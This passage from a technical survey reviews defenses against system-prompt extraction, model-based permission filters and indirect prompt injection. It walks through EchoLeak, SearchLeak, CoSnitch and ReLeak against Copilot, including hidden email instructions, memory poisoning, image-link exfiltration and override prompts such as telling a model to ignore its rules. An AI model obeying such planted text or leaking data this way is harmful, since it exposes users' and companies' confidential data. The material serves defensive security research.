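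The percentages are close, but the first concerns a single string and the other two concern whole applications. None of them measures how often ordinary users come across a system prompt, because the researchers were trying to extract it.

### Added instructions

The easiest defense is to tell the model more firmly to keep its prompt private. One version, the sandwich defense, places protective instructions before and after the user's message. Nayan and colleagues tested it on four open models against two automated attacks that adapt to the model's earlier replies. The attacks reconstructed between 73 and 95 percent of the prompts exactly without a defense, and between 22 and 93 percent with the sandwich. The defense helped most on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and barely helped on the much newer Qwen 2.5.

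Adding defensive instructions takes almost no extra resources and does little harm to ordinary answers. In tests by Yang and colleagues on three small open models, these instructions preserved answer quality better than most other defenses but allowed far more leakage than the strongest ones.

To find out why, Yang and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. For each answer, they calculated

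defense attention ratio = A(instruction) / (A(instruction) + A(request))

where A is the average attention that the answer pays to the tokens of the protective instruction or of the user's request. The ratio tended to be lower when the model leaked its prompt, and the difference was already visible at the first token of the answer. Yang and colleagues call this shift toward the request "attention drift".

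The drift in attention may not be the whole cause. A model that has begun to comply would attend more to the request, so low attention to the instruction could be partly a result of compliance. If the drift does contribute, it would help explain why adding another sentence to the prompt often makes little difference.

### Rewritten prompts

The wording of an instruction can matter more than its presence. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote 80 system prompts containing invented confidential details and kept the 46 that models reliably protected against direct requests. They then asked the models for the same prompts in other notations and file formats. The models often complied, apparently because they treated the request as a harmless formatting task.

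The researchers next had a reasoning model rewrite each prompt. The new version said that the ban covered partial and indirect disclosure, explained when to refuse, and put confidentiality ahead of any formatting request. The table shows the results for requests involving structured file formats.

| Model | Leaked before rewriting | Leaked after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97.8% | 67.4% |
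| LLaMA-3-8B | 95.7% | 76.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95.7% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.9% | 10.9% |

Leakage also fell for the other three models, but their published figures appear to be averages over several formats. The figures in the table seem to count a prompt as leaked if it leaked in any format, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

The developer rewrites the system prompt once, before release, so users don't wait any longer for answers. How much this reduces leaks varies widely. When the request disguised individual characters instead of changing the file format, LLaMA-3-8B leaked 78.3 percent of prompts both before and after the rewrite.

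The evidence also has weaknesses. The same model rewrote the prompts and judged whether they had leaked, although people checked a sample of its judgments. Sahu and colleagues counted any fragment or paraphrase as a leak, a stricter test of the defense than looking for exact copies. But they measured only leakage, not whether the assistants still did their ordinary work as well as before. The models tested are well behind current ones. Firmer wording can also backfire, as it did in Fairoze and colleagues' tests with secret numbers.

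### Prompts without readable words

Some defenses replace the text of the system prompt with learned vectors (lists of numbers), so the original wording is not in the context for the model to copy. PromptObfuscation uses a soft prompt, which is a set of vectors like those that represent tokens inside the model, but trained to steer the model without corresponding to any readable text. SysVec inserts learned vectors deeper inside the model.

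AREA, which Yang and colleagues designed, keeps the original wording and adds a soft prompt after the protective instruction. The soft prompt is trained to draw the model's attention back to that instruction, produce a fixed refusal when someone asks for the system prompt, and leave answers to ordinary questions unchanged.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on 50 public system prompts, with 200 attack requests for each model and about 5,000 ordinary questions. An AI judge scored leakage and answer quality from 1 to 10. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

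| Defense | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) | Training time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One added instruction | 6.14 | 7.64 | None |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 38.6 minutes |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 29.7 minutes |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 9.2 minutes |

Replacing the prompt protects it well but makes the application perform worse. The replacement learns the prompt's behavior from examples, so it can miss a rule that none of the examples involved. The pay assistant might keep its polite tone but fail to send payroll a question about an unusual bonus. AREA avoids most of this loss because the model still has access to the original rules.

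All three methods require access to the model's internals. A platform that runs its own models could offer them, but a company that rents a commercial model usually couldn't add them itself. The training also has to be repeated for each new system prompt.

AREA was less effective against a stronger attack. Yang and colleagues gave the attacker unrealistic help by selecting, in each round, the request whose answer came closest to the hidden prompt. After about 90 rounds, the similarity in meaning between the answers and the prompt reached about 0.67. Simpler attacks had reached 0.61 to 0.75 without any defense. The answers mostly paraphrased the prompt, so they revealed its ideas but little of its exact wording.

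### Detecting suspicious questions

A company can also try to block extraction attempts before they reach the model. AdvGuard, the system that Nayan and colleagues built, examines only the user's questions. A classifier first scores each question by itself and blocks obvious attempts. The software then links each remaining question to the most similar earlier one, provided the two are similar enough. For each group of linked questions, it calculates

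group score = sum of the similarities between linked questions

Someone who keeps rewording the same request produces a growing group of questions with a high score. Once a group contains at least 30 questions and its score stands out from those of other groups, a second classifier examines the pattern of links. If the classifier identifies an attack, the software blocks the rest of the session.

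In streams that mixed attacks with ordinary questions, AdvGuard detected between 91 and 100 percent of the attack questions and wrongly flagged at most 3.4 percent of the harmless ones. On the hardest attack, two existing detectors caught only about 35 and 71 percent. Placing AdvGuard in front of the models during the adaptive attacks reduced exact reconstruction of the system prompt to 1 percent or less. AdvGuard added an average of 33 milliseconds per question, which users would hardly notice.

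But many extraction attempts end too soon for the second stage to matter. In the audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, at least 272 of the 300 successful conversations consisted of a single user message. Against such attempts, AdvGuard relies on its first classifier, which caught at least 95 percent of the attacks in one set of tests but only 69 percent in another. Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard only in English, while more than half of the successful conversations in the audit involved another language.

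False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem in practice than in the tests, where one question in ten was an attack. Suppose a company's staff ask 10,000 questions a day and ten of them are extraction attempts. At a false-alarm rate of 3.4 percent, the software would flag about 340 harmless questions and catch at most ten attacks. A payroll officer who rewords a difficult question several times may look like an attacker. An attacker could use several accounts to avoid building up a group of questions, which Nayan and colleagues did not test.

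### Comparing the answer with the prompt

As a last defense against leaks, a simple filter can compare the model's finished answer with the system prompt and remove any text they share. In adaptive attacks run by Nayan and colleagues, this reduced the rate of exact reconstruction from 73–95% to 0–19%.

Much of the wording still got through. With the filter, the reconstructed prompts scored 0.34 to 0.66 on ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap, compared with 0.91 to 0.98 without a defense. A filter that looks for matching text can't reliably detect a translation or paraphrase, and a stricter one may block legitimate answers. For example, the pay assistant's prompt might contain the sentence "Payroll handles questions about individual pay," which is also the right answer for the analyst.

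This kind of filter works much better for a fixed string. It would have blocked every success that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues counted, because each required the exact secret to appear in the reply. An attacker could then ask for the string in an encoded form. If a developer knows which password the filter should look for, leaving it out of the prompt is usually simpler.

PromptKeeper detects leaks using the model's probabilities instead of matching words. It tests whether the probabilities for an answer look more like those of a leak than those of an ordinary reply. If they do, it discards the answer and generates another from a dummy prompt. Every flagged answer must therefore be generated twice, and the method requires probability data that a commercial service might not provide.

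The two teams that tested PromptKeeper reached different conclusions. Nayan and colleagues found that it reduced exact reconstruction to 1 percent or less on all four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues measured a leakage score of 5.85, barely better than the 6.14 for an added instruction, while answer quality fell from 7.64 to 5.57. PromptKeeper blocked leaks better on their other two models but again made answers worse. They think quality fell because ordinary answers vary so much that harmless ones look suspicious. The teams used different attacks and measures, so developers would need to test PromptKeeper on their own applications.

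### What a leaked prompt costs

This evidence supports OWASP's advice not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, because even the better defenses reduce leakage without ruling it out. OWASP also argues that disclosure of the prompt "does not present the real risk", which it places in what the developer stored there or expected the model to enforce. How well that argument holds depends on what leaked.

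The argument is strongest for credentials. One popular travel-planning application in the study by Yang and colleagues had the key to a mapping service in its system prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense. Access keys and similar secrets appeared in 1.6 percent of the leaking applications, or about 17. The developer should move the key into the tool's code and replace any key that has already leaked. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) places system-prompt leakage in the same standard category of software weakness as other exposures of sensitive information.

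A leaked rule is harmful mainly when nothing outside the prompt enforces it. OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt sets a $5,000 daily transaction limit. A customer who learns the limit gains little if the bank's payment system enforces it, but may get around it if only the chatbot does. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in the coding assistant Windsurf, where knowing the prompt could help an attacker misuse a poorly protected tool to obtain configuration files. Protecting the tool would remove the danger, while hiding the prompt would only have made the attack harder.

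About 0.8 percent of the leaking applications exposed their rules for resisting attacks, which an attacker could plan around. But OWASP notes that people can work out many of an application's restrictions by using it, so keeping these rules secret may not help for long.

The argument is weakest for intellectual property. Every leaking application in the study by Yang and colleagues disclosed its core instructions, which they say would let a competitor reconstruct or clone its functions. A developer can't move all those instructions elsewhere, because the model needs them to do its work. If the prompt is most of what a company sells, leaking it directly harms the company.

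Nobody has measured how large that harm is. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their leakage scores don't measure how useful a stolen prompt would be to a competitor. Copying a prompt doesn't give a competitor the product's customers, data or tools, although 4.7 percent of the leaking applications also disclosed content from their private document collections.

OWASP (2026) renamed the category "hidden context exposure" in the newer edition of its list, which it says draws on thousands of real security incidents. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the category moved from seventh place to eighth, and all ten risks from the previous list remained. SecureFlag explains that exposure becomes a security problem when the hidden text makes an attacker materially more able to do harm. A leaked database password would meet that test, unlike a leaked instruction to be polite.

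Platforms disagree about how to classify these leaks. All six platforms acknowledged the reports from Yang and colleagues. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and offered rewards. OpenAI's published policy is that model safety issues don't fit well in a bug bounty program, because they aren't separate faults that engineers can fix directly.

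## Learned permission filters and checks on the answer

A system prompt is a weak place to enforce permissions, but some permission rules are hard to write as ordinary code. An ACL grants or denies access to a whole document. Suppose the pay document has two pages on how the company sets salary bands, which any employee may read, followed by a table of individual raises. The permission filter hides all of it from the analyst. Someone could label each chunk separately, but a single paragraph may mix a general rule with one person's salary.

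Other permission rules depend on what the text means. A company might let staff learn how raises work but nothing about a particular colleague's raise. The answer "the newest member of your team gets nothing" breaks that rule without containing a name or a figure, and comparing user IDs can't detect the violation. Some designers want a model to enforce permissions because it can interpret the text. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) observes that ordinary models use all the information they have without recognizing its access boundaries, and trains a model to reason about authorization.

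### A model that judges questions and answers

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) replaces permission tags with a plain-language description of each role. A model first reads the description, a few worked examples and the user's question, and decides whether someone in that role may ask it. If so, the software adds the role to the question, searches for similar chunks, and has the same model write an answer. A smaller model checks that the retrieved text supports the answer. The first model then compares the answer with the role description and blocks it if it exceeds what the role allows. No step checks each chunk against the role, so a forbidden chunk can still enter the context.

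Lorenzo and colleagues tested ARBITER on 603 spell descriptions from the game Dungeons & Dragons, in which only certain kinds of character may use each spell. They wrote 389 questions, 261 that the system should block and 128 that it should allow. They compared ARBITER with a static filter that matches the user's role against tags on each document. With the best of four small open models, ARBITER reached 85 percent accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. The static filter's F1 was 0.93 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the answers.

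F1 combines precision, the share of blocked questions that were forbidden, and recall, which here means the share of forbidden questions that the filter blocked.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ARBITER's precision was 0.87 and its recall 0.91, which gives 0.89. Two thirds of the questions were forbidden, so a filter that blocked everything would score 0.80. The gap between 0.89 and 0.93 is therefore larger than it looks, as the approximate numbers of errors implied by the published precision and recall confirm:

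| Error, with the same model writing the answers | ARBITER | Static filter |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden questions let through, out of 261 | 24 | 5 |
| Allowed questions blocked, out of 128 | 35 | 32 |

ARBITER let through nearly five times as many forbidden questions. Some of the static filter's errors also had little to do with permissions. The search sometimes missed the right spell, and the model sometimes answered from its training, because the spells are on the public web. A model is unlikely to have seen a company's pay document in training.

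However, the static filter in the test had accurate tags, which many companies lack. With ARBITER, an administrator can change a role by editing a sentence.

### A separate component for each domain

A company can also train a model on its documents instead of searching them. A search filter can't restrict what the model learned, because that knowledge is in the model's weights. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that such a model can leak confidential training data to unauthorized users.

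Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, keep what the model learns from each security domain in a separate component. A security domain is a collection of records that require the same credentials, such as everything open to the payroll group. For each domain, they train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original model unchanged. When a user asks a question, ordinary code looks up S(u), the domains that user u may access, and the model answers with its original weights plus

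W(u) = ⋃ W(s), for every domain s in S(u)

where W(s) is the adapter for domain s. The analyst's question never passes through the payroll adapter, however she words it. The model makes no access decision, so this design has more in common with separate indexes than with ARBITER.

It also shares their difficulty with users who have access to several domains. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three solutions:

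| Version | What answers a user with two domains | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Activate | Both adapters, with their outputs averaged | 0.20 |
| Merge | One adapter made by merging the two | 0.18 |
| Union | One adapter trained on the records of both domains | 0.59 |

The accuracy gap is the drop in exact answers when the software switches on adapters for the wrong domains. A small gap means even the right adapters add little knowledge. These figures are for Llama-3.1-8B on short factual questions from ten domains. Averaging and merging both made the adapters interfere with each other, and averaging failed badly with more than two domains. Union worked best but needs an adapter for every combination of domains that some user can access.

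Jayaraman and colleagues don't consider the method ready for more than a handful of domains or for deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate cleanly from a model's shared abilities. Adapters also can't solve the problem of mixed documents, because everyone with access to a domain gets everything in it. And if a company restricts a document after training, it presumably has to retrain every adapter that was trained on that document.

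### Steering the model by permission level

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses contexts that already mix permitted and forbidden facts. The system takes the question, the context and the user's permission level, which another system must supply. It then adjusts the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model.

They first gave a model the same questions with and without a statement of the user's permissions and compared the hidden states. The differences followed a few consistent directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose hidden states contain 3,584 numbers, 13 directions captured 80 percent of the variation. PERMIT learns such directions and changes a hidden state h only along them:

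z = Rh

h′ = h + αRᵀ(z̃ − z)

R extracts the position z along the chosen directions. PERMIT then calculates the new position z̃ from z with a formula learned for each permission level, and α sets the strength of the change. The model continues from h′ with its weights unchanged.

Sun and colleagues tested this on a medical collection of about 16,000 documents, using four roles with four permission levels each. Leakage is the share of answers that disclosed something above the user's permission level. F1 here measures how well the answers gave the facts the user was allowed to have.

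| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: leakage | Llama-3.1-8B: F1 | Qwen2.5-7B: leakage | Qwen2.5-7B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Rules in the system prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| ControlNet, an earlier steering method | 1.0% | 0.616 | 17.7% | 0.617 |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |

PERMIT leaked the least while keeping most of the useful content. A weak adjustment left some leakage, and a strong one also suppressed permitted facts. Prompts that told Llama to ignore its rules or treat the user as an administrator raised leakage to 1.0 percent with PERMIT and 14.0 percent with rules in the system prompt.

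The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the model's replies, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attackers may succeed. They offer no formal guarantee and recommend adding PERMIT to existing access control. PERMIT requires access to the model's internals, as do the learned defenses for system prompts.

### The case for keeping the decision outside the model

*Privacy Conductor*, by contrast, argues that no one should leave authorization to a language model. Its gate is ordinary code that reads a label on each document, and the model receives only what the gate permits. The main experiment tested a compromise in which a model writes the labels once and the gate enforces them.

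The researchers created 105 documents for a fictional clinic and 24 people who might request them, which gives 2,520 access decisions. When a person wrote the labels, the gate followed the policy in every decision, permitting 259 and denying 2,261. The researchers then had six models write the labels, one of them in two configurations.

The models chose the right sensitivity level for 78 to 86 percent of the documents. They were less reliable at listing who may read a document. The best configuration reproduced the person's list for 80 percent of documents and the worst for 23 percent. With the resulting labels, the gate wrongly released documents in 9 to 64 cases and wrongly refused in 26 to 100, depending on the configuration.

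The labels were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the same request five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed. A majority vote of the five did not reliably help. For Claude Sonnet 5, the vote produced 66 wrongful releases, more than any single attempt. Larger models were no more dependable, since GPT-5.4 matched far fewer of the access lists than its two smaller versions.

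*Privacy Conductor* attributes these failures to missing information. A model can tell from a medical record that it concerns a diagnosis, but not which nurse should see it, because someone at the clinic has to decide that. A more capable model can't recover a decision that isn't in the text, although it could apply a written policy more consistently.

Even where a law supplied the rule, the models made serious mistakes. On 214 disclosures from court cases under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, the most accurate model agreed with the courts 87.8 percent of the time. But only 20 of the disclosures were illegal, and the model allowed 11 of those.

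This evidence counts most against ARBITER, where a model infers from a role description what someone is allowed to know. It counts less against PERMIT, which is given the permission level and only has to apply it, and hardly at all against Permissioned LLMs, where code selects the adapters. The evidence is also limited because one person wrote the reference labels, and another might have disagreed with some of them, though that can't explain why the same model gave inconsistent answers.

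The gate also labels whole documents, so it would hide the salary bands along with the raises, the problem that led designers to learned filters. A company could have a model suggest how to split and describe its documents, and have the person responsible for those documents approve each list of readers. *Privacy Conductor* recommends a similar division of work but does not test it.

### Checks on the finished answer

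If a forbidden fact reaches the model, software can still check the answer before the user sees it. Redaction removes recognizable kinds of text, such as phone numbers or people's names. A rule that deletes salary figures would miss the sentence "Sales gets nothing next year" because it contains no figure.

An overlap guard does for a protected document what the matching-text filter does for a system prompt. It might list every run of eight consecutive words in the document and remove any run that also appears in the answer. If g₈(x) is the set of eight-word runs in a text x, the guard enforces

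g₈(released answer) ∩ g₈(protected document) = ∅

A third method has a second model read the answer and judge whether the user may see it. ARBITER uses such a judge as its final step. Without the other filters, this judge caught 87 percent of forbidden requests with Qwen2.5-14B but only 44 percent with DeepSeek-r1. Judges can also be weaker in some languages than in others. Liu and colleagues cite a judge that screens questions before the model answers. It stopped extraction attempts in English but left 7.5 percent leakage in Arabic and 17.5 percent in Swahili.

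These checks have a worse record than permission filters. Liu and colleagues' survey includes 14 papers that mainly measured whether answers revealed protected wording or personal details. Judging by the survey's percentages, attackers who adapted to the system's replies recovered protected content in five of those 14 papers, compared with one of the 26 papers on access control. Some of the access-control papers may not have tested against such an attacker.

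### Copied words and disclosed facts

Liu and colleagues also used their 192 test documents to check whether preventing copying keeps facts secret. They wrote three questions about facts in each document. Without a defense, in 64 to 89 percent of cases the models copied at least 20 consecutive tokens from documents they were not supposed to quote. An eight-word overlap guard reduced this to zero.

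Zero was the expected result, since a copied run of 20 tokens will normally contain eight consecutive words. The guard did much less to protect the facts. An automated attacker could ask three questions, adjusting each one to the previous replies. Against Qwen3-8B with the guard on, it recovered 3.3 percent of the hidden facts after one question and 48.3 percent by the third. It also identified the source document of an answer 42.5 percent of the time.

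Preventing copying doesn't prevent disclosure, because a fact can be restated in different words. An eight-word guard would let through "No raises for sales" even as an exact quotation, because it has only four words. It would also let through "Sales salaries will stay where they are", which conveys the same fact in new words. The guard therefore doesn't protect the pay document, where the fact itself is secret, though it might satisfy a publisher that sells access to its books, because its customers may learn the facts but not reproduce whole passages.

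The exact rate will differ in other settings. The test used only 192 documents, so the uncertainty range around 48.3 percent runs from 36.7 to 60.8. The rate for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B was 31.7 percent. Some of the documents came from Wikipedia, so a few of the facts may already have been in the models' training data. But human raters found a similar pattern in a third model, Phi-4-14B. The guard reduced the share of answers that revealed substantial content from 66.7 to 38.9 percent.

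The jump from 3.3 to 48.3 percent is also a reason for caution about the wider literature, because a test limited to one question would have made the overlap guard look almost perfect. Of the 118 surveyed papers, 92 percent reported better protection, but 51 papers allowed the attacker a single question, 25 allowed none, and only 11 allowed several questions that could adapt to earlier replies.

The choice of test material can also make a defense look stronger than it is. The most common test collections were public question-answering sets with little confidential text to leak, and only 16 papers considered an attacker who was an authorized user. The analyst is an authorized user, and she can ask more than one question.

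### Hiding the question from the model that writes the answer

A developer can limit what the user's words can influence instead of checking the answer afterwards. *Highlight & Summarize* (Cherubin and Paverd, 2025) divides the work between two components. The highlighter reads the question and the retrieved documents and selects relevant passages. Ordinary code confirms that each passage is an exact, unbroken extract of at least a minimum length. The summarizer, a language model, receives only those passages, without the user's question. It guesses what question they answer and writes the reply.

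This greatly reduces a user's control over the reply. If a document has N tokens and a passage may have up to K, the summarizer can receive at most N × K different passages from it. With N = 1,000 and K = 100, the limit is 100,000 passages. A user typing directly to a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could send 50,000¹⁰⁰ different 100-token messages. The minimum passage length also prevents a user from forming a new sentence from scattered words.

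Cherubin and Paverd tested the design with 1,028 prompts that had succeeded in an earlier attack competition. The prompts were meant to make the system use an email tool without permission. They succeeded 81 percent of the time against an ordinary assistant and never against the full design. They succeeded 93 percent of the time against the highlighter alone, so the protection came from the separation, not from a more resistant model.

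An AI judge rated 95 percent of this version's answers correct on one set of questions and 89 percent on another, compared with 94 and 86 percent for an ordinary assistant. But this version took 8.7 seconds per question instead of 0.8. The design also can't do calculations that depend on the question, such as adding annual leave to public holidays, because the summarizer doesn't receive the user's request for a total.

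This version also rarely declined to reply when a document didn't contain the answer. It did so 1 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the ordinary assistant. That could mislead the analyst. Once the permission filter has removed the pay document, the highlighter might select a loosely related passage from the handbook, and the summarizer would present it as the answer to her question about next year's raises.

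Cherubin and Paverd designed the system to stop users from misusing an assistant, and they treat the extraction of confidential information as out of scope. They assume that the attacker already knows every document. The highlighter receives the question and the documents together. If the pay document reached it, it could select the passage on sales raises, and the summarizer would turn that passage into a clear answer. A company would still need to filter the documents by permission before passing them to the highlighter.

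The design also requires documents that the company has inspected and trusts. The code checks that a passage comes from a document but doesn't check the passage's content, so an instruction planted in the document could reach the summarizer word for word.

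## Instructions hidden in retrieved documents

A planted instruction can cause a leak without breaking any permission rule. Suppose a company that runs training courses emails a payroll officer to propose a date for a course. The email also contains a hidden instruction addressed to the officer's assistant. Later, the officer asks the assistant about next year's budget for raises and training. The search finds two relevant items, and the permission filter checks both:

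P(officer, email) = permit

P(officer, pay document) = permit

Both decisions are correct, so both texts enter the context. If the model follows the hidden instruction and the assistant can send data out, the assistant becomes a confused deputy that can use the officer's access to reveal the planned raises to the training company. The company has no right to read the pay document, but the software never evaluates P(training company, pay document).

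### Four conditions for theft

Willison argues in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that a system is open to data theft through hidden instructions whenever it combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The attack also needs the model to treat the attacker's text as an instruction, and it fails if any of these four conditions is missing.

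| Condition | In the example | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text reaches the model | The search retrieves the training company's email | The model never receives the instruction |
| Private data is within reach | The pay document is in the context, or a tool can fetch it | The model has nothing confidential to send |
| The model follows the text | It treats part of the email as a request | The officer gets an ordinary answer |
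| Data has a route out | The assistant's answer makes the officer's browser contact an outside server | Only the officer sees the answer |

The chance of a theft on any one question is the product of four probabilities, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose a malicious email enters the context for 10 percent of questions, private data is within reach in half of those cases, the model obeys 2 percent of the time and the route out always works. Then

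0.10 × 0.50 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.001

or one theft per thousand questions. A staff that asks 5,000 questions a day would suffer about five thefts a day. Halving the model's obedience would halve that number, while closing every route out would reduce it to zero. Only the third condition depends on the model's behavior. Ordinary code can control the other three, though each control makes the assistant less useful.

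This kind of theft is consistent with Arceo and Narsing's finding of zero leakage under prompt injection, because they counted only another tenant's data as a leak. The payroll officer's case would also count as zero leakage, since the officer is allowed to read everything the search returned. A permission filter controls what a user may receive, but it doesn't check who wrote the text or where the answer goes next.

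### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security research group Aim Labs reported a flaw of this kind, which it named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The public record of the flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), is dated June 11, 2025. A CVE number identifies a publicly disclosed software flaw. EchoLeak received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

Security researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click flaw because the victim didn't have to click on anything or even open the attacker's email. The attacker, who had no account at the company, only had to send the email. The victim then had to ask Copilot a question on a related subject. Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak* gives the example of a question about earnings reports, which retrieves the attacker's email together with real company data. The injected text could then direct the model to anything in the context, including other documents and earlier messages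 in the conversation.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, examined the safeguards that failed. They fall into three classes:

- A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, but it let the email through.
- A filter removed links to outside addresses from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognize every way of writing a link or an image.
- A content security policy, which is a list of the domains that a web page may contact, limited where the browser could load images from. The list included a Microsoft service that would pass requests on to addresses outside it.

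Browsers load images automatically, so the data could leak as soon as the answer appeared. Each safeguard checked one place for something suspicious, such as an odd phrase or an unapproved domain. None tracked the pay figures from a private document into a request that a stranger had written.

Aim Labs described this as a failure of trust boundaries. Its researchers argued that an email with no privileges shouldn't be able to connect to privileged data through the model, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. They proposed the name "LLM scope violation" for such cases. Willison thinks the problem isn't new and doesn't need a name, because language models have never been able to take the source of text into account once they process it. On either view, the software around the model has to track where each piece of text came from.

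The injected text could also stop Copilot from citing the malicious email in its answer, so a user who checked the citations would have found nothing odd. Citations that a model chooses are therefore an unreliable way to detect this kind of attack, but a log of everything the search retrieved would still list the email.

Microsoft patched the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Admin By Request's *EchoLeak* found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Besides closing the particular gaps, Reddy and Gujral recommend separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt, filtering input and output more strictly, tightening the content security policy, and basing access decisions partly on where text came from.

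There was already reason to expect more flaws like it. Zenity Labs points out that the same attack path had been public for almost a year, and Willison had seen similar thefts demonstrated against about a dozen products.

### SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak

Researchers disclosed three more sets of flaws in Microsoft's assistants in 2026. The security company Varonis found SearchLeak and CoSnitch. Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security in September 2025, found ReLeak and published its findings on December 3 (Simonovich, 2026).

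| Flaw | Product | What the user had to do | Data at risk | Patched | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask an ordinary question | Anything in the context | May 2025 | None |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Click a link | Emails, meetings, and SharePoint and OneDrive files | Early June 2026 | Varonis mentions none |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Click a link | Connected email, files and calendars, plus chat history and saved memories | August 18, 2026 | None |
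| ReLeak (three flaws) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask an ordinary question | Anything the user may read | September 17, November 11 and November 15, 2026 | None known on December 3 |

The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned SearchLeak its CVE number on June 4, and TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* dates the patch to the same month.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker's text arrived in a link to Microsoft's own site rather than in a document, and Copilot treated it as something the user had typed. The software cleaned the finished answer, but the browser had already acted on the version Copilot was still writing. A Microsoft search service on the list of approved domains then contacted the attacker's server. Varonis stresses that the theft needed all three weaknesses. Two of them were familiar types of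 web flaw that would have been hard to exploit here without the assistant.

The data at risk included salary information in company files and one-time security codes sent by email, which could let an attacker into the victim's other accounts. Copilot searched with the victim's full permissions, so oversharing of files would have exposed more data.

CoSnitch also began with a link whose text ran as the user's own request. Such a link should only fill in the question box and let the user decide whether to send it, but Copilot sent it automatically. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), Copilot could then read connected accounts and send data out using its ordinary ability to fetch web pages. The United Nations University notes that the flaw affected only the consumer version of Copilot, although people may well connect personal accounts that contain work email.

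CoSnitch also included an indirect injection. If a user asked Copilot to summarize an attacker's web page, text on the page could add an instruction to Copilot's persistent memory. The instruction would affect later conversations, and changing a password didn't remove it. UNU advises users to review and reset the memory themselves. A patch that stops new instructions from entering memory wouldn't necessarily delete old ones.

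Attacks using the three ReLeak flaws began with an unread email, as in EchoLeak, but each flaw let data out by a different route. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes one flaw that used images in Copilot's answers, one that used files Copilot created, and one that used its code interpreter, which runs small programs in an isolated environment. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions failed to block any of them.

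Monitoring the conversation isn't enough to catch the second route. In tests reported by the Russian security site SecurityLab, Microsoft's servers sent out the data one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, when they processed the new file in the background. The user didn't have to open the file. The third route broke Microsoft's documented guarantee that the isolated environment allows no network traffic in either direction.

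The first route passed data through the same Microsoft search service as SearchLeak, as SecurityLab points out, but did not require a click. Cato reported its findings between July 29 and August 20, after Microsoft had patched SearchLeak in June. This suggests that the patch blocked one way of reaching the service, but that data could still leave through it.

Varonis and Cato sell security products and have an interest in dramatic findings, but Microsoft patched all the flaws, so there is little doubt that they were real. None of the published accounts reports a success rate, so they give much less information about how reliably the attacks worked. The lack of known attacks is encouraging, but it may partly be because they are hard to detect. Varonis found that a theft through CoSnitch looked like any other web request from Copilot.

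Such flaws may also be getting easier to find. Cato's researchers used AI agents to design tests, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Cato judged that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak.

### Marking untrusted text

One defense is to make outside text look different to the model. Microsoft researchers Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) call this spotlighting in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. The software might put markers around a retrieved email, insert a special character throughout it, or encode the whole text. The system prompt tells the model to treat anything marked this way as information, never as an instruction.

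In tests on GPT models, spotlighting reduced the success rate of injections from more than 50 percent to less than 2 percent, with little effect on ordinary tasks. It adds little overhead and works with models the company can't retrain. Encoding the retrieved text separates it most clearly from the rest of the prompt, but a weaker model may have trouble reading it.

At a success rate of 2 percent per email, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The test also used old models and attacks that did not adapt to the defense. Ye and colleagues found that models often judge a text's role by its style, regardless of its markers, which is another reason to doubt that marking alone can be made reliable.

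Marking also depends on the software correctly identifying which text came from outside. It would not have helped against the links in SearchLeak and CoSnitch, because the software treated the text in those links as the user's own.

### Injection classifiers

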